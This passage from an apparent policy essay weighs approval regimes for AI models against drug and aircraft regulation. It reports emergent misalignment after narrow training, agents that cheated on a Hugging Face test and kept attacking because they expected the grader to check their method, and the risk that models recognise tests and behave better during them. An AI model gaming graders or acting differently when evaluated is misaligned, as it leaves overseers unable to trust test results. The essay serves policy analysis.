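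The proposals for AI involve much shorter reviews. Hassabis's standards body would have up to 30 days to review a model before each release, the same maximum as in President Trump's executive order. Even 30 days would be too long for a product that changes every 22 days if each update needed its own review. An advance plan avoids separate reviews for updates that stay within agreed limits. Developers could also update their models less often. The technology does not require a new personality every three weeks, and the main drawback of waiting would be that users kept an older model with known faults.

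### Small changes with wide effects

Aircraft engineers can change a maintenance log program without retesting the altitude alert program if partitions keep the two apart. A language model's weights have no such partitions, and the same weights help produce its computer code, medical advice and jokes.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that the model behaved in troubling ways about 20% of the time, although the training data contained no instructions to praise extremists or advocate violence. The effect appeared in several model families. Researchers call it emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour in many others.

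OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that training on wrong answers in one narrow area can have this effect, and links it to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a "misaligned persona". *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with the same data and settings, and interprets the result differently. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the retrained model said it would make kindness mandatory. The researchers found this odd but more idealistic than malicious, and suspected that the training had removed the model's restraint without giving it bad aims. Under both interpretations, training on code changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

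*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also found that the damage varied between questions. Measurements of the model's internal activity, taken before the narrow training, could predict some of this variation. If that holds for ordinary updates, developers might learn which behaviour to test most carefully. But the prediction would still be statistical, whereas an aircraft engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code.

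A broad test can catch a common effect with few questions, but it would probably miss a rare one. If 20% of answers to unrelated questions are troubling, ten independent questions have an 89% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 1%. The experiments used deliberately faulty data, so they do not show how often normal training has such effects. But the spread of the goblin habit in OpenAI's models shows that an ordinary reward can also affect answers it was not meant to change.

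The comparison with aircraft software fails for any change to a model's weights, because engineers can't show that the rest of the model is unaffected. The comparison with biological medicines still holds, because a company that changes how it makes a protein can't trace every effect either, so it compares the whole product before and after. Developers can keep some safeguards outside the weights. For example, if separate software controls which files a model can open, engineers can check that the limit still works after they retrain the model.

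### Models that recognise a test

Measuring a wing does not make it stronger, but an AI model might behave better when it detects a test. The test results would then not predict how it behaves with ordinary users.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests in normal use. If it recognises 90% of test requests as tests and answers all of those safely, its failure rate in the test will be only 0.1%. If it recognises every test request, it will never fail the test, whether there are 3,000 trials or 3 million.

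The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that models reason about how a test will score them. OpenAI reports that some agents read the published paper and code for the test. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. In this case, reasoning about the test led to worse behaviour, and the incident does not show that the agents would have behaved well to pass a safety test.

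Regulators have dealt before with products that recognise tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, and researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real conversations. They can also release an update to a few users first and monitor the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive software, and investigators could find it. A model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and its written reasoning might not reveal this.

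A developer can wait for evidence from real use before correcting a fault like flattery. It can't responsibly wait for such evidence about help with biological weapons, where a single failure might be catastrophic. The more dangerous the ability, the more the decision to release depends on tests done beforehand, but a model might recognise those tests and behave differently during them. This weakens the assumption, common to devices, aircraft and medicines, that a product behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. For the worst hazards, developers would need other protection that works even if test results are misleading, such as limits on who has access to the model and which tools it can use.

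### Weights that nobody can recall

After Massengill's medicine killed people in 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. In June 2026, Anthropic could use its own computers to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Rasser explains that the government had only forbidden access by foreigners without a licence, but Anthropic concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

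A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake much faster than a drug company or aircraft manufacturer. That speed is a reason to allow lighter review of small updates, as long as the company keeps the previous version ready and someone is watching for faults. It is a weaker reason when people depend on the model, or when the harm happens before anyone notices the fault.

Change control stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or make anyone install an update. The weights fit in a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* compares having that file to having trained the model oneself. People who have it can copy it, remove the safeguards and keep using it after the developer releases a safer version.

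Change control depends on somebody keeping control of the product, so the analogy fails once a model's weights are published. An assessor could review only the decision to publish, and would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards and add better tools. Hassabis wants the same requirements for open and closed models, but a hosted model might pass because of a filter that would no longer apply once its weights were public. TechCentral also notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

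### The debate over approval

Carpenter and Ezell's doubts concern a simplistic version of approval regulation, so they do not rule out a scheme designed around the differences between a model and a drug. Several supporters of approval regulation have proposed forms of it for AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). A drug company has to convince the FDA that its product is safe, which Hinton said takes about a billion dollars of work, and he thought AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). His comparison is with a drug's first release and does not address how a regulator should treat later updates.

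Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review is meaningful oversight only if it can lead to consequences, and that independent experts should check companies' claims. She also observes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. That supports her case for independence, but it would make a competent regulator hard to staff.

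*Certified Safe* makes the fullest case for requiring AI models to be approved. It argues that developers already work in stages that suit official checkpoints, that few companies can afford to train a dangerous model, and that approval would make them disclose what they know about risks. It would base the process on aircraft certification, on the grounds that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, where certification had failed in its handling of a change to the aircraft, the part of the process that matters most for AI updates.

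The proposal also describes serious obstacles. Officials would have to write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable test for each one. A company might use a model internally without permission, and a threshold based on computing power might not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

Even a few models could require many decisions. If ten developers each updated one model every two weeks, a regulator would receive 260 updates a year. That number alone is manageable, since the FDA received 3,657 510(k) notices in fiscal year 2024. But FDA reviewers usually compare a new device with a familiar one for a stated use, while reviewers of frontier models would often have neither a familiar model for comparison nor a stated use.

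Supporters disagree about who should have the power to block a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body backed by the government, with reviews that are voluntary at first and mandatory later. His version could start sooner, but it would be reviewing the companies that fund it.

Rasser proposes a review agency established by law, with safeguards against capture. Critics of such an agency expect companies to capture it or politicians to misuse it. Rasser replies that this danger already exists, because officials shut down one company's models after another company made claims that nobody had publicly verified. The June shutdown supports his argument that officials need a fair procedure and milder remedies. It is weaker evidence for requiring approval of every release, since an agency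 could investigate a reported jailbreak and order a correction without having approved the model first.
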